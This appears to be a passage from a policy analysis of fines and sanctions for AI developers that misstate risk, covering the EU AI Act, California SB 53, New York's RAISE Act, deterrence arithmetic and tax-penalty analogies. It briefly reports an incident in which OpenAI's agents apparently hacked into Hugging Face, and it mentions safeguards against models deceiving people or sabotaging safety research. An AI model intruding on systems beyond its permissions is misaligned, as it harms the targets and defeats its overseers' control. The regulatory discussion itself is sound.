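| AI Act, exempted systems | Misclassifying a system to avoid the high-risk duties, or failing to correct it in time | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover | With the classification rules, on 2 December 2027 |
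| AI Act, replies to national authorities | Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, including by misleading the Commission or refusing access | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Making false statements, breaking one's own framework, or failing to publish or report | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
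| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps, according to the text published by Osborne Clarke. A recruitment start-up with a turnover of €5 million would face at most €150,000 under the 3% rule. Article 80, on exempted systems, refers to the Act's general list of fines without naming a tier, but the 3% tier fits best because it covers the duties of high-risk providers.

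Article 80 is lenient towards providers that cooperate. If a national authority finds that an exempted system is high-risk, it must order the provider to bring the system into compliance by a deadline. It can fine the provider for missing the deadline, or for having misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. Proving that purpose will be difficult. A provider could claim the exemption on a weak argument, sell the product for two years, and correct the classification when an authority questions it. Unless a member state adds its own penalty, that provider may pay no fine.

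The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models even if they were only negligent. It can also request safety measures, restrict a model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled. If a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. But its power to fine these providers is only four months old, so developers can't yet judge from its record what to expect.

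California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Both conditions must hold, so a developer that sincerely believed a claim without reasonable grounds could still be liable. The ban covers every frontier developer, but the section on penalties mentions only large ones and states no fine for smaller developers that break the ban.

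Both states greatly reduced their penalties while drafting the laws. California's legislature cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly. New York originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the reduced version on 27 March 2026. A developer that operates in New York without filing the required disclosure statement also owes $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company this large.

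### California's first disputes

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had itself rated the model "High" for cyber risk. Its framework called for safeguards to stop a model at that level from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't applied them.

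OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only for a model that could also operate independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the same documents.

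California's good-faith exception might not help a developer in this position, because it applies to false statements. Failing to comply with one's own framework is a separate violation with no such exception, so a developer that honestly misread its framework could owe up to $1 million. That seems fair, since the developer wrote the framework and could have clarified it before the release. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

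The second dispute began when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. Under SB 53, developers must report most kinds of incident only if they involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should not have vetoed his earlier, broader bill. Ziosi and her co-authors also want California to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents.

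The state pursued OpenAI anyway. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued, blaming the attack on a lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026) and accusing OpenAI of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). A developer can therefore face greater legal exposure than the fine for a missing report suggests. But a lawsuit after an attack is a slow and uncertain way to punish a wrong risk assessment, and it does nothing about wrong assessments that happen to cause no harm.

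### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a calculating company if the chance of detection multiplied by the fine is greater than what the company gains. The chance of detection is the share of models that the authority checks, multiplied by the share of errors that a check catches. The smallest fine that deters is therefore

fine = gain / (share of models checked × share of errors caught)

Suppose a developer can launch a model four weeks early by understating its risk, and the head start is worth $400 million. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is about a tenth of four weeks' revenue. Suppose also that a check catches 60% of such understatements.

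| Share of models checked | Chance of detection | Fine needed | Share of a $50 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | $13.3 billion | 27% |
| 20% | 12% | $3.3 billion | 6.7% |
| 100% | 60% | $667 million | 1.3% |

A $1 million cap falls far short in every row. The developer earns $400 million in 28 days, so it makes back $1 million in less than two hours. Even if the authority caught every error, the fine would deter only misstatements worth less than $1 million. The attorney general could count several violations in one case, but with a 60% chance of detection, it would take 667 violations to offset the $400 million.

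The European maximum of 3% would be $1.5 billion for the same company. A fine of that size would deter only if the authority checked at least 44% of models. The authority would also have to be willing to impose fines near the maximum. If it usually settled for a quarter of that, or $375 million, the developer would gain more than it paid in fines even if it was certain to be caught.

Since there are only a few dozen frontier models, checking all of them is a more realistic deterrent than checking a few and raising the fine to $13.3 billion. The higher fine would look cheaper for the authority, but it might bankrupt the developer, and the AI Act requires penalties to be proportionate. It would also fall, by chance, on only one in 33 companies that did the same thing.

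The formula leaves out other harms a developer could face, such as lawsuits and the loss of customers or staff, which reduce the fine an authority needs to impose. These harms matter most to well-known companies. The formula also assumes that the developer knowingly takes a risk by making a false claim. Many wrong self-assessments are honest mistakes, and a larger fine would help prevent those only if it led developers to take more care.

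### A penalty scale from tax

Tax law has long had different penalties for different kinds of mistake. Schedule 24 of Britain's Finance Act 2007 sets them as a percentage of the tax that the error would have cost the Treasury. Taxpayers who took reasonable care pay no penalty for a mistake. For everyone else, the percentage depends on intent and on whether they disclosed the error before they had reason to think HMRC was about to find it (an "unprompted" disclosure).

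| Kind of error | Highest penalty | Lowest after a prompted disclosure | Lowest after an unprompted disclosure | A similar error by an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 30% | 15% | 0% | It tested an earlier version of the model by mistake |
| Deliberate | 70% | 35% | 20% | It left out a result that it knew was above the threshold |
| Deliberate and concealed | 100% | 50% | 30% | It left out the result and altered the logs |

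American federal tax law has a simpler scale, with a penalty of 20% for negligence and 75% for civil fraud. The AI Act lists similar considerations, including intent, negligence, financial gain, cooperation, and whether the company reported its own infringement. But it gives them no weights, so a developer can't predict how much reporting itself would reduce its fine.

An AI authority that wanted to copy the British scale would need to base its penalties on something other than unpaid tax. The nearest equivalent is the developer's gain, such as the $400 million from the early launch. Because estimating that gain would be contentious, the authority could instead use a rougher measure, such as the model's revenue during the weeks when it should have had stronger safeguards.

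A taxpayer has to pay the missing tax as well as the penalty, so a British taxpayer caught deliberately understating their tax can owe 170% of the tax at stake, plus interest. A developer can't give back a four-week head start, so its fine should include the value of that head start. In the example, a deliberate error would cost up to $680 million and a concealed one up to $800 million. If the authority checked every model and each check had a 60% chance of detecting an error, the average cost would be up to $408 million or $480 million, just enough to outweigh the $400 million gain. If it checked only one model in five, the average cost of a concealed error would fall to $96 million.

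Independent reports help tax authorities manage with few audits. AI authorities lack such reports, so if they adopt the percentages used for tax penalties, they also have to check nearly every model.

The scale also depends on telling carelessness from deceit, which is hard in tax. It may be somewhat easier at an AI company, where test logs and internal messages can show that a team saw an alarming result before somebody left it out. The authority should have to prove intent before it applies the higher rates, and should otherwise treat the error as careless. Failing to keep the logs should carry its own penalty, so that developers don't benefit from missing records. California's law already goes partway by requiring developers that redact a published document to keep the original for five years.

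HMRC can also suspend a penalty for carelessness for up to two years and cancel it if the taxpayer meets conditions meant to prevent a repeat. The same approach would suit a developer that tested the wrong version of its model. The condition might be an automatic comparison of version records before every release, which would improve safety more than collecting the penalty would.

### Rewarding developers that report their own errors

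Outsiders would probably not have discovered the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters if the company had not disclosed it. A heavy fine after that disclosure would encourage other developers to stay silent. Under the tax penalty scale, a careless error can carry no penalty if the taxpayer discloses it unprompted.

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out how lenient an authority can be towards offenders who report themselves. It can offer them a guaranteed penalty equal to, or slightly below, the average penalty they would face by staying silent. Offenders then prefer to report, and the expected penalty for breaking the rules stays about the same. The authority saves the effort of finding them, and offenders who dislike risk are better off too.

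The early launch example shows a weakness in the tax scale. A developer that deliberately understated the risk and then confessed unprompted would owe at least 120% of its gain, or $480 million. If it said nothing, it would have a 60% chance of owing $680 million, or $408 million on average, so a developer trying to minimise its expected penalty would say nothing. The authority could lower the penalty for confessing, but not below the developer's $400 million gain, because then the developer could launch early, confess in the fifth week and keep the difference.

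A better solution is to raise the penalty for developers that get caught. With a penalty of $1 billion, which is within the European limit for a company of this size, a developer that stays silent would pay $600 million on average. Confessing would then be cheaper, at $480 million, but would still cost more than the developer gained.

For careless errors, the authority could reasonably waive recovery of the gain as well as the penalty if the developer reports the error promptly and fixes it. In AI, an early warning can prevent serious harm, which matters more than collecting the fine. The authority should define "promptly", for example as within a week of discovery and before it has announced which claims it will check. If a developer discovers a careless error and doesn't report it for months, the penalty should reflect that the delay was deliberate.

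Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they have done. A developer that stopped testing too early may not know that its model is dangerous, and a lower penalty for self-reporting can't lead it to report a danger it hasn't found. Leniency therefore works better for failures the developer knows about, such as unmonitored traffic or omitted results, than for weak elicitation, which outside checks have to find.

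### What people do after an audit

Tax research suggests that a check can improve later self-assessments even when the penalty is modest. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw studied more than 53,000 British Self Assessment returns from HMRC's random audit programme. Because HMRC chose the returns at random, the researchers could compare audited people with similar unaudited people. Audited people reported more tax for at least five years afterwards. The extra revenue from those years was about 1.5 times what the audits themselves brought in.

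Only people whose returns had contained errors changed their behaviour, and the effect faded faster for kinds of income that vary a lot from year to year. Advani and his co-authors conclude that audits work mainly by giving the tax authority information. Once HMRC knows a landlord's actual rent, a much lower figure the next year will stand out. Fear of audits would not explain as easily why the effect lasted longer for stable income.

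Checking an AI developer also gives the authority information that makes later misstatements harder. The authority learns which tests the company has, how its scores respond to larger token budgets, and how it resolves doubtful cases. If next year's report omits a test that the company used to run, the authority can ask why. But AI models change so much from year to year that this knowledge will probably be out of date within months. The five-year effect is a reason to expect some lasting benefit from a check, but it doesn't justify waiting five years before the next one.

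The Danish audit experiment also found that people who received a letter threatening an audit declared more income of the kind that only they reported. The effect was larger when the letter said an audit was certain than when it gave a 50% chance. An AI authority that plans to check every model should therefore say so publicly.

### Whether fines would make developers test or publish less

A developer can't knowingly make a false statement about a capability it has never looked for. If an authority punishes only developers that knew about a danger, developers have a reason not to look for one.

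A developer can have a large incentive not to test thoroughly. Suppose a thorough test costs $2 million and has an 8% chance of revealing a danger that a quick test would miss. If it reveals one, the developer has to delay its launch and loses $400 million. The thorough test therefore costs the developer $34 million on average, including $32 million from the possible delay. If the developer runs only the quick test, there is an 8% chance that the test misses a danger, and the authority has a 60% chance of finding a missed danger. The fine would have to exceed about $708 million to make the thorough test worthwhile, slightly more than the $667 million needed to deter a deliberate misstatement.

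If an authority fines only deliberate falsehoods, developers can avoid fines by testing too little to discover that their claims are wrong. The authority therefore has to penalise inadequate testing as well, which requires minimum standards for elicitation, such as a set number of attempts and a token budget. A developer that meets the standard but still misses a capability has taken reasonable care and should not be fined. One that ran a single attempt without tools should be fined even if its model turns out to be harmless, because it had no good grounds for its claim.

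Fear of liability could also make developers say less in public. A comment on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, including in interviews and blog posts. Lawyers tend to advise clients to say less when a statement can lead to a fine.

A large developer in California that leaves out the required summary of its risk assessments faces the same $1 million maximum fine as one that makes a false statement, so withholding required information is no safer than misstating it. The objection that penalties discourage disclosure is stronger for voluntary disclosures. Much of what outsiders know about developers' mistakes comes from reports that were longer and franker than any law required. The good-faith exception protects developers that publish such reports, as long as they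 take reasonable care. Because California's legislature had added that exception, it had less reason to also reduce the maximum fine by 90%.

Authorities can also encourage candour by never penalising a developer for admitting uncertainty. A developer that writes "we could not rule this out" should have to adopt the safeguards that the uncertainty warrants, but should face no other consequence. If regulators treated such admissions as evidence of wrongdoing, developers would soon start writing "we found no evidence of danger" instead, which is often just as true but much less informative.

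### Sanctions other than fines

The mildest useful sanction is a corrected report, published in the same place as the original, in which the developer states what was wrong, what the correct result is, and which conclusions depended on the error. This takes little effort and helps everyone who relied on the claim, including other developers that compare their models with the one assessed. A corrected report would have been appropriate for Anthropic's statement about its employee survey, which METR considered inaccurate and expected the company to correct. Such a report is a weak deterrent unless customers or investors pay attention to it.

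Restricting a model's release costs the developer far more and also reduces the danger. The authority might limit access to vetted customers, switch off a risky tool, or suspend sales until the developer adds safeguards. If each week of sales is worth $100 million, a seven-week suspension costs as much as a $700 million fine. At a 60% chance of detection, the expected loss is $420 million, which exceeds the $400 million gained by launching four weeks early. A state that caps its fines at $1 million could deter far more with a power to suspend sales, but SB 53 provides only civil penalties for a wrong self-assessment.

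Suspensions also hurt customers who did nothing wrong, so the authority should reserve them for understated risks that could lead to serious harm. A suspension comes too late if the developer has replaced the model before the check is finished. In that case, the authority could require an outside check before the developer releases the next model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro once people have downloaded its weights, so the check has to come before release. Afterwards, the authority can only punish the developer and warn the public.

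More frequent checks are also a sanction, because they take up the developer's staff time and make its next misstatement more likely to be exposed. If the authority checks ten random claims per report instead of two, the chance of exposing a particular false claim rises from 5% to 25%, and the fine needed to deter that claim falls by four fifths. This sanction suits a developer with a record of careless errors, but the authority pays for much of the extra work unless it charges the developer.
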